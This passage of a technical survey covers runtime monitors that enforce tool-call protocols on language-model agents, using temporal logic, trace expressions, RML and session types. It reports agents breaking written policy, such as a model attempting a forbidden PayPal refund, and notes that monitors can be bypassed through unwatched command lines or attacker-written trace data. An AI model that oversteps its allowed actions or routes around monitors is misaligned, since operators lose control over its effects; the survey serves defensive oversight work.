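# Runtime enforcement of interaction protocols for tool-using and multi-agent language model systems

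## Tool-using agents, protocols and monitors

An interaction protocol specifies which messages and tool calls may occur, in what order and under what conditions. In runtime enforcement, a second program, called the monitor, checks each step of a running program against the protocol and intervenes when the next step would break it. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory before 2010, for operating systems, downloaded code and distributed services. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply it to agents built on large language models, which now move money, change records and write to customers.

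### The agent loop and a refund agent

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and send messages. The model only turns text into text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the system as a tool runner, which executes functions and holds their data, and a runtime, which connects the tool runner to the model. The runtime sends the prompt to the model and receives text back. If that text contains a tool call (a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments), the runtime parses it and passes it to the tool runner. The tool runner executes the function, which may change a database, and returns a result. The runtime appends the call and the result to the prompt, and the loop repeats.

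After a model proposes a tool call and before the call runs, ordinary code is always in control. Almost everything in this field depends on that interval. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through the tool calls it leads to.

For example, a shop's refund agent might have four tools. `verify_identity` compares the customer's details with the account. `propose_refund` records an order and an amount and returns a proposal number. `approve_refund` sends the proposal to a human supervisor and returns the supervisor's decision. `issue_refund` pays the customer. The shop wants the agent to verify the customer and obtain approval before it pays, and to send the customer a notice afterwards.

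The simplest way to impose a protocol is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. But those instructions are only input to the model. They make a premature `issue_refund` call less likely but do not prevent it, because the runtime will execute any well-formed call it can parse. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A scripted customer who had paid by credit card wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account and had instructions to complain if refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, may well follow such a rule more often. Even a high compliance rate does not guarantee that every call follows the rule, however, and a shop that handles a million refunds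 will see some violations.

### What MCP and A2A leave open

The word "protocol" also refers to the existing standards that agents use to communicate. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey et al., 2026) classifies nine open-source standards for communication between agents, or between agents and tools, and lists policy enforcement among the remaining research gaps. The two standards relevant here are MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to one another.

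Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a client runs a tool by sending a request with the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and its arguments. The release of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so each request is now self-contained and any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle, such as the proposal number above, and the model passes it back as an argument. The MCP specification lets the model choose which tool to call and does not prescribe how users interact with the system. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but the application has to implement this.

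A call to `issue_refund` with well-formed arguments is therefore a valid MCP message whether or not anyone has approved the refund. The proposal number does not show that the call is authorized either. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, warns that a handle is only an identifier and does not prove that the agent presenting it may use it, so the application has to check this on every call. A single server may also not have enough information to determine whether a call should be allowed. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project observed that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. For example, if the identity check runs on one server and the payment on another, neither server can observe which happened first.

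Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is instead meant to let independent agents, possibly from different vendors and with no view of each other's internals, find each other and work together. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 standardizes an agent card (who the agent is and how to reach it), a task, a message, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. A task passes through states such as submitted, working and completed. If the refund agent delegates the payment to a separate payment agent, it can learn through A2A that the payment task is complete. These states track the progress of any task, and none of them represents the shop's rule about approval.

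The gap predates language models. Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)*, note that the order of calls is crucial to using a programming interface correctly, but that documentation usually omits it or describes it informally. In their example, a client should authenticate, fetch a resource, and then revoke its access token. If the client fetches first, it may cause an error or a deadlock or, worse, the server may return the data.

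### Events, traces and two kinds of rule

To state the order precisely, one first has to fix what counts as a step. An event is one observable step: a tool call, a tool result, a message or a human decision. The sequence of events in one run is its trace, and the part seen so far is a prefix. With short names for the events that matter, a correct refund has the trace

verified · proposed · approved · issued · notified

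The names need precise definitions. `approved` must mean that the supervisor said yes, not just that someone requested a decision, and `verified` must mean that the details matched. Kamath and colleagues apply this in their rule for order lookups, which requires an earlier user search, a result other than "user not found", and a match between the user found and the owner of the order.

"No refund before approval" is a safety property: every violation shows up in some finite prefix. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), uses a definition by Leslie Lamport. If Γ is the set of allowed traces and σ[..i] is the first i steps of a trace σ, then Γ is a safety property when

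σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

Every forbidden trace has a prefix that no later events can repair. The prefix verified · proposed · issued is an example, because a later approval does not undo the payment.

The rule "every refund is followed by a notice", by contrast, is a response obligation. No finite prefix can violate it, because the notice may still come after `issued`, however long the customer has waited. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property. If the notice must come within five events, a prefix with five further events and no notice violates the rule, and no later event can undo the violation.

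Temporal logic gives such rules an exact notation. Its usual operators are these, with φ and ψ for any conditions and ¬ for "not":

| Symbol | Reading | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next event | X notified: the next event is the notice |
| F φ | φ holds eventually | F notified: a notice goes out at some point |
| G φ | φ holds always | G ¬issued: the agent never pays |
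| φ U ψ | φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does come | ¬issued U approved: no payment until an approval arrives |
| φ S ψ | ψ held at some point up to now, and φ has held since | ¬revoked S approved: someone approved, and nobody has revoked it |

In linear temporal logic (LTL), the response obligation becomes G(issued → F notified), which means that whenever "issued" holds, "notified" must hold then or later. The variant LTLf suits an agent session that ends because it describes finite traces, whereas LTL originally described infinite ones.

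The correct formula for the safety rule is (¬issued U approved) ∨ G ¬issued, which means that either no payment precedes the approval or there is no payment at all. The second part is needed because "until" requires the approval to come eventually. If the supervisor refuses and the customer leaves, the finished trace violates ¬issued U approved even though no refund was paid. The full formula still covers only the first refund, because one approval satisfies it permanently. With two refunds in a session, the rule has to match proposal numbers, and plain temporal logic has no variables for them.

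### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Runtime verification checks a run against such a formula, either while it happens or afterwards from its recorded trace. Unlike model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and needs a complete model of it, runtime verification examines one execution. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart stress in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that it also works on a black box. Of the two methods, only runtime verification is realistic for a language model.

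A monitor sees only a prefix of the trace, while the formula concerns the whole trace. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: a formula is satisfied if every continuation of the prefix satisfies it, violated if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise. They argue that two verdicts would mislead, because a monitor would have to report true or false before it had seen enough of the trace to decide. They also give a procedure that turns any LTL formula into a finite-state machine that reports the verdict at the earliest possible event. The machine's size can in theory be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but nearly all the machines for a well-known collection of specification patterns had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

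The third verdict is not very informative for response obligations, because G(issued → F notified) remains undecided forever. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, a companion paper by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, splits this verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on whether the formula would hold if the trace stopped now. The verdicts for a correct refund are as follows.

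| Latest event | No refund before approval | Every refund followed by a notice |
|---|---|---|
| verified | undecided | undecided, possibly true |
| proposed | undecided | undecided, possibly true |
| approved | satisfied | undecided, possibly true |
| issued | satisfied | undecided, possibly false |
| notified | satisfied | undecided, possibly true |

If `issued` had come third, the middle column would have changed to "violated" at that event and stayed there. The right-hand column never reaches a final verdict while the session is open. Once the session closes, the trace is complete and the formula is either true or false under LTLf. In the scheme of Xiao and colleagues, a trigger that still has no response at the end of the session counts as a failure, but by then it is too late to prevent it.

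### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can prevent violations of, rather than just detect, if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break the policy. He concluded that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. This excludes rules about information flow, which compare a run with what would have happened in others. The monitor also cannot predict how the run will continue, and the run may end at any moment, so it must stop a run whose steps so far violate the policy, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. Finally, it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these three conditions are safety properties.

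Schneider gives an example similar to the refund agent. After a customer has paid, a monitor can block the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, a monitor can block every call after `issue_refund` except the notice, but the agent can still end the session without sending it.

The converse is false, because such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. The requirement that a notice arrive within sixty seconds is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it by halting the agent, since time continues to pass. Schneider observes that a limit counted in execution steps is enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. This does little for the customer, who never receives the notice even though the rule is satisfied.

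Schneider also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. The first assumption is harder to satisfy for agents. If the refund agent can also reach the payment system through an unrestricted command line, a monitor that watches for `issue_refund` will miss any refund made that way.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) described monitors that can change a program's actions as well as halt it. Their truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. They require that any monitor's output obey the policy (soundness) and that a run that already obeyed it keep its meaning (transparency).

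How much more a monitor can enforce with the extra powers depends on how strictly transparency is defined. Under the strict definition, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, the monitor must pass each action of a lawful run before it examines the next. If the program may do anything in any order, all four automata then enforce exactly the safety properties. To enforce more, the monitor would have to alter an unlawful prefix that could still become lawful, and if the run did become lawful, the monitor would have interfered with it. Under the looser definition, effective enforcement, the output need only be equivalent to the input. An edit automaton can then enforce any property of finite runs by withholding actions until the sequence so far is lawful and then releasing them together. In their example, a customer at a market takes apples and pays for them. The monitor withholds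 the taking until the customer pays, then lets both actions through as one transaction.

The "any property" result mostly does not get around Schneider's limit for tool calls. A monitor could hold back the refund until the agent had written the notice, and then release both. But the agent normally waits for the result of `issue_refund` before it writes anything, because the notice should contain the amount and a reference number. Ligatti and colleagues themselves name precise enforcement as the right standard for interactive programs that need a return value before they continue, and a tool-using agent is such a program.

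Two other ways to ensure the notice is sent look better. The first is for the monitor to insert it. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate insertion with the San Francisco cable car, where a monitor shows the passenger's ticket on boarding. This is harmless because showing the ticket twice is allowed, and an automatic notice is also harmless if the shop does not mind the customer receiving two. The monitor cannot insert the approval, however, because it cannot produce a supervisor's decision, just as it cannot produce the secret keys and passwords that Ligatti and colleagues mention. The second way is to constrain the program in advance. If the shop's own code sends a notice at the close of every session that contains a refund, no run with a refund can end without one, and even a monitor that can only halt may let the temporarily incomplete prefix pass.

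Monitors for language model agents often block a call, return an error message to the model and let the loop continue. They seldom halt the run. Schneider found that notifying the program instead of halting it does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Notification can improve task success, the share of tasks that reach their required outcome, because an agent that learns why its refund failed can get the approval.

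### Where enforcement can act

Enforcement can begin before the model chooses a tool. For example, the runtime can leave `issue_refund` out of the list of tools in the prompt until the trace contains an approval. Since the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, tool lists no longer vary between connections, so the agent's own runtime, or a proxy in front of the server, must do this filtering. The runtime must also reject calls to tools that are not on the current list, since a model can still generate a name it has seen before.

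Enforcement can also act while the model is still writing a tool call. Kamath and colleagues check the partial call and make the model regenerate the part that would break a rule. This method requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which commercial providers do not expose, so for closed models Kamath and colleagues resample the whole call.

According to Xiao and colleagues, most runtime safeguards for tool use intervene after the model proposes a call and before the call runs. Enforcement at this point requires no access to the model's internals and works with any vendor's model. The Model Context Protocol now copies the tool's name into a message header, so a gateway can authorize a call without reading the message body. The name is enough to enforce a rule such as "this agent may never issue refunds", but the gateway also needs the history of earlier calls to enforce a rule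 about their order, and the call's arguments to enforce a rule about amounts.

The last opportunity is a human decision, where the monitor pauses the call and a person allows or refuses it. MCP supports this in the middle of a call. The server returns a result of type `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the person's answer attached. The answer becomes an event in the trace, and later rules can depend on it.

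An operator can use several of these points at once. Schneider showed that monitors working in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a filter on the tool list and a check before execution do not weaken each other. Together, though, they can block more than the shop intended.

### τ-bench: simulated customers and final outcomes

Evidence on how well agents follow such rules often comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark that Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra published in 2024. The agent receives a written policy and tools for working with the database of a fictional retailer or airline. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent does not see. In the PayPal case above, the script specifies the customer's name, the order, where the refund should go, and what to say if the agent refuses. When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares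 the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. A successor, τ²-bench (2025), adds a telecommunications setting in which the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them.

Scoring by final outcome catches a refund to the wrong account, because the error is recorded in the database, but it is much less reliable at catching steps taken in the wrong order. In one retail task that Kamath and colleagues describe, a customer wants to return a camera, and the policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. An agent under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge outputs against a written policy, looked up the order and disclosed its details without any identity check. A lookup doesn't change the database, so if the agent then completes the return correctly, the final state is the same as after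 a compliant run, and the violation is visible only in the trace. Kamath and colleagues therefore report conformance to the rules separately, and their utility measure counts a task only if the agent both completed it and complied with the policy. This measure is stricter than task success, which must be taken into account when comparing their results with those of systems that report task success alone.

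## Trace expressions: agent protocols and monitored chatbots

Whereas a temporal formula states a property that every trace must have, a trace expression describes the allowed traces as steps in sequence, alternatives, and steps that may overlap. Companies tend to write their refund procedures this way, so translating a written policy into a trace expression can be quite direct.

Trace expressions come from a group at the University of Genoa that has monitored conventional software agents since 2012. These agents run hand-written plans in languages such as Jason and contain no language model. *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2016) presents trace expressions as a successor to global types, which describe a conversation among several agents from an outside observer's viewpoint. The group's global types covered only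 interactions between agents, but trace expressions accept any kind of event, so they can in principle cover tool calls. They also have an intersection operator, which lets an author write several rules separately and impose them all at once.

### From expression to monitor

The smallest part of an expression is an event type θ, which is a condition on events, such as `approved`. Larger expressions combine smaller ones, here τ₁ and τ₂, with the operators below. (The original papers write the shuffle as a single bar.)

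| Expression | Traces it allows | What happens when event e arrives |
|---|---|---|
| ε (empty trace) | only the trace with no events | no step is possible |
| θ:τ (prefix) | an event of type θ, then a trace of τ | if e matches θ, τ remains |
| τ₁ · τ₂ (concatenation) | a trace of τ₁, then a trace of τ₂ | τ₁ takes the step; if τ₁ may end here, τ₂ can take it instead and τ₁ disappears |
| τ₁ ∨ τ₂ (union) | the traces of either side | one side takes the step and the other disappears |
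| τ₁ ∧ τ₂ (intersection) | the traces that both sides allow | both sides must take the step |
| τ₁ ∥ τ₂ (shuffle) | a trace of τ₁ interleaved with a trace of τ₂ | one side takes the step and the other stays as it is |

An expression "may end" if it allows the empty trace. A prefix cannot end, a union may end if either side may, and the other binary operators may end only if both sides may. Recursive expressions are defined by equations, such as T = ε ∨ θ:T, which allows any number of events of type θ. Every loop must pass through a prefix, which guarantees that the monitor can determine in finitely many steps whether an event is allowed.

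With a further event `refused`, for a supervisor who says no, the refund protocol could look like this:

```
Refund   = (verified:ε ∥ proposed:ε) · Decision
Decision = (approved:issued:notified:ε) ∨ (refused:(ε ∨ proposed:Decision))
```

The agent verifies the customer and proposes the refund, in either order, and then the supervisor approves or refuses the refund. If the supervisor approves, the agent pays it and sends the notice. If not, the session may end or the agent may make another proposal.

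The monitor stores a single expression, which describes everything that may still happen. At each event it applies the rules in the right-hand column of the table and stores the result. A correct refund goes as follows.

| Event | Expression that remains |
|---|---|
| (start) | (verified:ε ∥ proposed:ε) · Decision |
| verified | (ε ∥ proposed:ε) · Decision |
| proposed | (ε ∥ ε) · Decision |
| approved | issued:notified:ε |
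| issued | notified:ε |
| notified | ε |

When `approved` occurs, the part before the dot can end, so the monitor matches the event against `Decision` and keeps only the branch of the union that starts with an approval. The expression left after the last event is ε, which can end, so the run is complete. If the session closed one event earlier, the remaining expression would be `notified:ε`, which cannot end, and the monitor could report an unfinished protocol.

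The monitor rejects the forbidden trace proposed · verified · issued at its last event. As in the correct run, the monitor holds (verified:ε ∥ ε) · Decision after `proposed` and (ε ∥ ε) · Decision after `verified`. When `issued` arrives, the part before the dot cannot take any step, and both branches of `Decision` start with a different event. No rule applies, so `issued` violates the protocol.

The monitor's next step depends on whether the refund has been paid. If the monitor blocked the call, no refund happened, and it should keep the expression (ε ∥ ε) · Decision so that the agent can still get the approval and pay. Ferrando (2026) draws this distinction between rejected attempts and completed effects in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. A monitor that tracks attempts stays in violation after one bad request, so a system that blocks on every violation will refuse later requests even when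 they are valid. Resetting the monitor after each rejection does not always solve this, because it can erase an approval or a revocation that still matters.

`Refund` is also too strict. An order lookup in the middle of the session would count as a violation, because the expression does not mention lookups. Ancona and colleagues solve this with a filter, θ ≫ τ, which passes the events that match θ to τ and ignores the rest. A shop would monitor `relevant ≫ Refund`, where `relevant` matches the six named events.

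### Comparison with temporal logic

LTL can express one kind of rule that trace expressions cannot. The formula F notified excludes the infinite trace in which the notice never comes, while a trace expression that allows every finite wait also allows the infinite one. A monitor cannot detect this difference at run time, since no finite prefix refutes F notified. Ancona and colleagues therefore compare the two notations by the verdicts a monitor can reach on a prefix (satisfied, violated or undecided). They prove that every LTL formula has a trace expression that is equivalent in this sense.

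The proof starts from the finite-state machine that Bauer and colleagues construct for a formula. Each undecided state becomes an equation, and each transition out of that state becomes a prefix. The construction drops transitions to a "violated" state and sends transitions to a "satisfied" state to the constant 1, which allows every trace. For "no refund before approval" the result is a single equation:

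T = (other:T) ∨ (approved:1)

Here `other` matches every event except `issued` and `approved`. There is no branch for `issued`, so a refund issued before an approval is a violation. After an approval, any event is allowed.

The converse fails, because trace expressions can count. That formula, as noted earlier, stops protecting the shop after the first approval. Suppose the shop wants refunds never to outnumber approvals. Ancona and colleagues have a pattern for stacks, in which a program may never remove more items than it has added, and for refunds it becomes

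Count = ε ∨ approved:(Count ∥ (ε ∨ issued:ε))

Each approval adds a copy of (ε ∨ issued:ε), which permits one refund. After two approvals the monitor holds Count ∥ (ε ∨ issued:ε) ∥ (ε ∨ issued:ε). Two refunds use up both permissions and leave Count ∥ ε ∥ ε. No rule then allows a third refund, because `Count` can only start with an approval. Without the inner "ε ∨", each approval requires a refund before the session may end, so the numbers of approvals and refunds must be equal, like opening and closing brackets.

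No LTL formula can check that refunds never outnumber approvals. Its monitor has a fixed number of states, so if approvals can grow large enough, two different totals, say 40 and 50, must lead to the same state. The monitor then gives the same verdict on 41 refunds, although 41 refunds are a violation after 40 approvals and allowed after 50. In practice a shop might settle for a limit of ten refunds per session, which a finite-state machine can handle, so the extra power of trace expressions matters less for short sessions than the theorem might suggest.

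With intersection, trace expressions can describe sequences that no context-free grammar can. Ancona and colleagues use it to specify n events of one type, then n of a second, then n of a third. Suppose an agent makes a batch of n proposals, gets n approvals and then pays n refunds. One natural specification is the intersection of two rules: the approvals match the proposals, and the refunds match the approvals. But given proposed · proposed · approved · issued, the monitor accepts the refund although one approval is missing. The remaining expression allows no further event, so the monitor reports a violation only at the next step, after the refund has been paid. Ancona and colleagues give an equivalent expression that also requires all events of the third type to come last, and it rejects the refund immediately. Anyone writing an expression to block calls therefore has to check both whether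 and when it rejects a bad trace.

### Ambiguous expressions cost more

Suppose the author had written the refusal branch as

(refused:ε) ∨ (refused:proposed:Decision)

The allowed traces are the same as before, but when `refused` arrives, both sides can take the step, and the event doesn't determine which one the run will follow. The monitor has to keep both results, ε and proposed:Decision, and rewrite both at the next event. Shuffles and concatenations can cause the same ambiguity, and the set of candidates can keep growing if ambiguous events keep arriving. Ancona and colleagues therefore concentrate on deterministic expressions, in which all results of the same events allow the same traces. Here, taking out the common prefix, as `Decision` does, removes the ambiguity. For a shuffle of two sequences that start with the same event, the deterministic version they give is noticeably longer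 than the original.

The choice of operators also affects the size of a specification. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with the alternating bit protocol, where a sender alternates between two kinds of message and each kind needs an acknowledgement before the sender uses it again. The expression grows exponentially with the number of event types if it uses only prefix and union, but linearly with filters and intersection, which let the author write one short rule per constraint.

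### Parameters that capture data

`Count` still has a gap. If the supervisor approves proposal 17 and the agent pays proposal 18, there is one approval and one refund, and the monitor accepts. Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric Trace Expressions for Runtime Verification of Java-Like Programs*, describe an operator <x; τ> that solves this problem. The variable x has no value until an event supplies one, and the monitor then substitutes that value throughout τ. For refunds one could write

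```
Refunds = ε ∨ <p; proposed(p):(One ∥ Refunds)>
One     = (approved(p):issued(p):ε) ∨ (refused(p):ε)
```

When the agent makes proposal 17, the monitor substitutes 17 for p in `One`, so this copy accepts only an approval or a refusal of proposal 17. The copy of `Refunds` beside it has a fresh variable for the next proposal. After proposed(17) · proposed(18) · approved(17), no rule applies to issued(18), because the part for 18 still requires a decision. A second variable could capture the amount, so that the monitor rejects a payment that differs from the proposal.

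Every open proposal makes the expression longer. Ancona and colleagues want monitoring time to grow only linearly with the length of the trace. They report that they achieved this in some cases in early experiments by simplifying the expression after each step, for example by dropping finished parts such as ε ∥ ε.

Captured data also has to be trustworthy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines monitors written in metric first-order temporal logic, another language with variables, on recorded agent attacks. It warns that more discriminating rules come to depend on trace content that an attacker can write. Likewise, if p came from a customer's email instead of the refund server, the customer could choose the value that the monitor matches.

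### Several monitors and enactable protocols

A single monitor for all agents can become a bottleneck. Ferrando's doctoral thesis, *An Unexpected Journey* (2019), therefore includes algorithms that decentralise the checking of trace expressions, and a tool, RIVERtools, for writing and splitting them. Decentralisation usually starts with projection, which keeps the messages that one agent sends or receives and replaces all others with ε.

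Projection can lose a rule about the order of events at different agents. Suppose a support agent receives the supervisor's approval, a separate payment agent pays, and the two never exchange a message. Each agent's part of the protocol contains only one of the two events, so neither local monitor can determine which came first, as with two separate MCP servers. The designer would have to let one monitor observe both events or add a message from the support agent to the payment agent.

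The agents themselves face the same difficulty. A protocol is enactable if agents that each follow their own part reproduce the global protocol without extra communication. Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues (2019), in *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols*, give the example of Alice, who cancels a booking with Bob and then books with Carol through the same platform. Alice sends the messages in the right order, but Carol's arrives first, and the platform charges Alice for a night at Bob's. "Cancel before booking" is ambiguous here. It could mean that:

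- the cancellation leaves before the booking leaves
- the cancellation arrives before the booking arrives
- the cancellation arrives before the booking leaves
- the cancellation leaves before the booking arrives.

Ferrando and colleagues combine each of these readings with six models of message delivery, from immediate delivery to no guaranteed order. For each combination, a Haskell program of about 300 lines compares the traces of the projected parts with those of the global protocol. If the two sets of traces are equal, the protocol is strongly enactable. If the parts produce only some of the allowed traces, it is weakly enactable, so the agents are safe but more restricted than the designer intended. The platform needs the cancellation to arrive before the booking, and Alice's protocol meets this requirement only if the network delivers messages immediately, in the order they were sent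 across all agents, or at least in order for each sender.

Two results, one on ordering and one on choice, look useful for agent designers. If the agent that receives the first message also sends the second, a protocol can require the first to arrive before the second is sent and be enactable under all six models, because the agent that has to wait sees the first message arrive. This favours having the support agent both receive the approval and request the payment. A protocol in which either A writes to B or B writes to A is enactable only with immediate delivery, since otherwise both may start. If A alone chooses between writing to B and writing to C, the protocol is enactable under all six models, though Ferrando and colleagues have to assume that all the agents treat A's choice consistently. All of these results also assume that each agent follows its part, which a language model may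 not do, so an enactable protocol still needs a monitor.

Monitors can also miss events. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) attaches probabilities to the events possible in each state. In its example, a Mars rover is due to receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. The message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, a command for maximum speed with 0.05, a stop with 0.03 or a command for low speed with 0.02. If nothing arrives, the monitor follows all four possibilities and weights each by its probability. This helps estimate the system's state, but it seems a poor basis for releasing a payment when an approval event is missing, because looking up the approval is safer.

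### RML and RV4JaCa

The Genoa group's practical tools use the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which builds on trace expressions. An RML event is a set of named values, such as the sender, receiver and content of a message. An event type lists the values an event must contain, and the keyword `let` introduces variables.

*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann et al., 2022) connects an RML monitor to JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason agents with a programmable environment and organisation. A component called the sniffer observes every message between agents, and a second component converts each message to JSON and sends it to the monitor over the web. If the monitor reports a violation, a special monitor agent receives the report and warns the agents involved, but the application has to handle recovery.

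Engelmann and colleagues tried it on a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. The staff member talks to a chatbot, and software agents validate and optimise the plan. One rule stops the user from changing the subject while a validated plan awaits a decision. The other requires an answer after each question:

`Main = {let ag1, ag2; question(ag1, ag2) answer(ag2, ag1)}*`

After one agent asks another a question, the next message must go from the second agent back to the first. The rule names no particular agents, so it still applies when someone adds an agent to the system. But it allows only one unanswered question in the whole system, so if two pairs of agents talk at once, the second question is a violation. Replacing the repetition with a shuffle would allow parallel conversations. Engelmann and colleagues call their results promising but report no timings or violation counts,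 so the case study mainly shows that the parts work together.

### RV4Chatbot

*RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) connects an external monitor to an intent-based chatbot. Such chatbots classify each user message as one of a fixed set of intents, extract parameters such as a position, and respond with answers or actions that a developer wrote in advance. RV4Chatbot wraps the component that chooses the response. The wrapper sends the monitor the recognised intent, and then the chosen action before the chatbot carries it out. If the monitor returns a negative verdict on either one, the chatbot shows an error message and waits for new input.

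Of the two implementations, only the one for Google's Dialogflow fully follows this design. In Rasa, an open-source chatbot framework, the wrapper is an extra policy, a component that selects the next action. It needs about 150 lines of code and three lines of configuration. But Rasa policies work from the actions already taken, so the added policy can stop the chatbot only right after a wrong action. Gatti and colleagues accepted this limitation to keep installation simple. For Dialogflow, they wrote a script that generates a separate program from an exported chatbot to control the conversation. That program consults the monitor before it performs an action, so it can prevent a violation.

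The test case was a chatbot that places objects on a simulated factory floor, with three properties:

- the user may not add an object at an occupied position
- a request such as "to the left of Robot3" must refer to an object that is on the floor
- the intent classifier's confidence must exceed 60% for every message.

The position rule captures the coordinates x and y of each new object and intersects the rest of the protocol with the constraint "no further object at x, y". As Gatti and colleagues print the rule, it does not free a position when the user removes the object, so a later request to put an object in the same spot would be a violation even though the spot is empty. The test conversation removes both robots at the front but never puts another object there.

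Gatti and colleagues measured response times over a 12-message conversation with no monitor, with a dummy monitor that always approves, and with the real monitor. The monitor made no visible difference to response times. Rasa was slow on the first message with or without a monitor, because it sets up the conversation then. They replaced the simulated factory with a dummy script, so the times cover only the chatbot and the monitor. On correctness, they report only that the monitor "always works as expected". Twelve messages are too few to show how the monitor's overhead grows as the rule accumulates constraints, and they leave larger conversations and more properties to future work.

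They also left generative chatbots for later, because intents may be unavailable there. This obstacle now looks smaller for agents that call tools, because a tool call is already a name with parameters, much like a classified intent. A wrapper could pass `issue_refund` and its arguments to an RML monitor without a classifier. Free text would remain a problem, because deciding whether a message to the customer counts as a refund notice still requires some judgement of its content.

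### Proposals for language models

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) combines monitors and language models so that each supports the other. Monitors treat the model as a black box and check its outputs for forbidden text or violations of ordering rules. Models translate written requirements into formal rules and predict how a trace is likely to continue, so that a monitor can warn of a violation before it occurs. If a prediction seems unreliable, the monitor discards it and falls back on the events it has observed.

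This is a vision paper without experiments. For a refund agent, translation looks like the most practical part. Ferrando warns that a rule written by a model cannot be taken at face value, but a person can review the resulting protocol once and then reuse it for every session. Prediction adds less where a monitor already controls every call, because the monitor can wait until the agent requests the payment and block it then. Prediction would be more useful for a vehicle, which cannot stop instantly, although Ferrando acknowledges that querying a large model may take too long in that setting.

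No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to run a trace expression or RML monitor on a language model agent. The closest is AgenticRV, the system in Ferrando's October 2026 paper, which monitors agents through MCP, A2A and LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows. AgenticRV does not prescribe a specification language. Its main experiment combines Reelay, a temporal-logic monitor, with an ordinary Python monitor that checks outgoing reports, and the chosen requirements needed both. Ferrando also proves that such a setup prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions that do not depend on the language of the rules: all effects pass through a checkpoint, the system handles them one at a time, the monitor rejects every unsafe effect before its release, and blocking an effect actually stops it.

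Other recent work uses other languages or has other aims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which checks conversations with language models against past-time temporal logic. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses RML to specify rewards for reinforcement learning. The Genoa group's recent paper *The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, mentions a language model's chain of thought as one possible source of traces, but the group plans to use RML on Jason agents.

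The missing experiment should not be hard to set up, because AgenticRV accepts external monitors that exchange JSON over the web, and the RML monitor in RV4JaCa already does this.

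## Session types: a protocol monitor inside LangChain

Session types, unlike trace expressions, already have a monitor that runs on language model agents. A session type describes the messages between two parties from the viewpoint of one of them: what it sends, what it receives, and in what order. For the refund agent, the other party can be the shop's system, which runs the tools and passes on the supervisor's decision. (Multiparty session types cover more participants by starting from one global protocol.)

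| Notation | Meaning | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| !a | send a | !Issue: the agent requests the payment |
| ?a | receive a | ?Paid: the payment result comes back |
| !{a, b} | internal choice: this party picks which message to send | after a refusal, the agent tries again or closes the session |
| ?{a, b} | external choice: the other party picks | the supervisor approves or refuses |
| . | then | !Issue.?Paid |
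| rec X. … X | go back to the point marked X | another proposal after a refusal |
| end | the session is over | |

If `Propose` both records a proposal and requests a decision on it, the agent's side of the protocol could be

```
!Verify.?{ NoMatch.end,
           Match.rec X.!Propose.?{ Approved.!Issue.?Paid.!Notify.end,
                                   Refused.!{ Retry.X, Close.end }}}
```

The shop's side follows mechanically. Swapping every send with a receive, and every internal choice with an external one, gives the dual type:

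```
?Verify.!{ NoMatch.end,
           Match.rec X.?Propose.!{ Approved.?Issue.!Paid.?Notify.end,
                                   Refused.?{ Retry.X, Close.end }}}
```

At each point, either party can now receive any message the other may send. Session types usually also give each message a data type, so `!Issue(Int)` must carry a whole number.

### What a type checker needs

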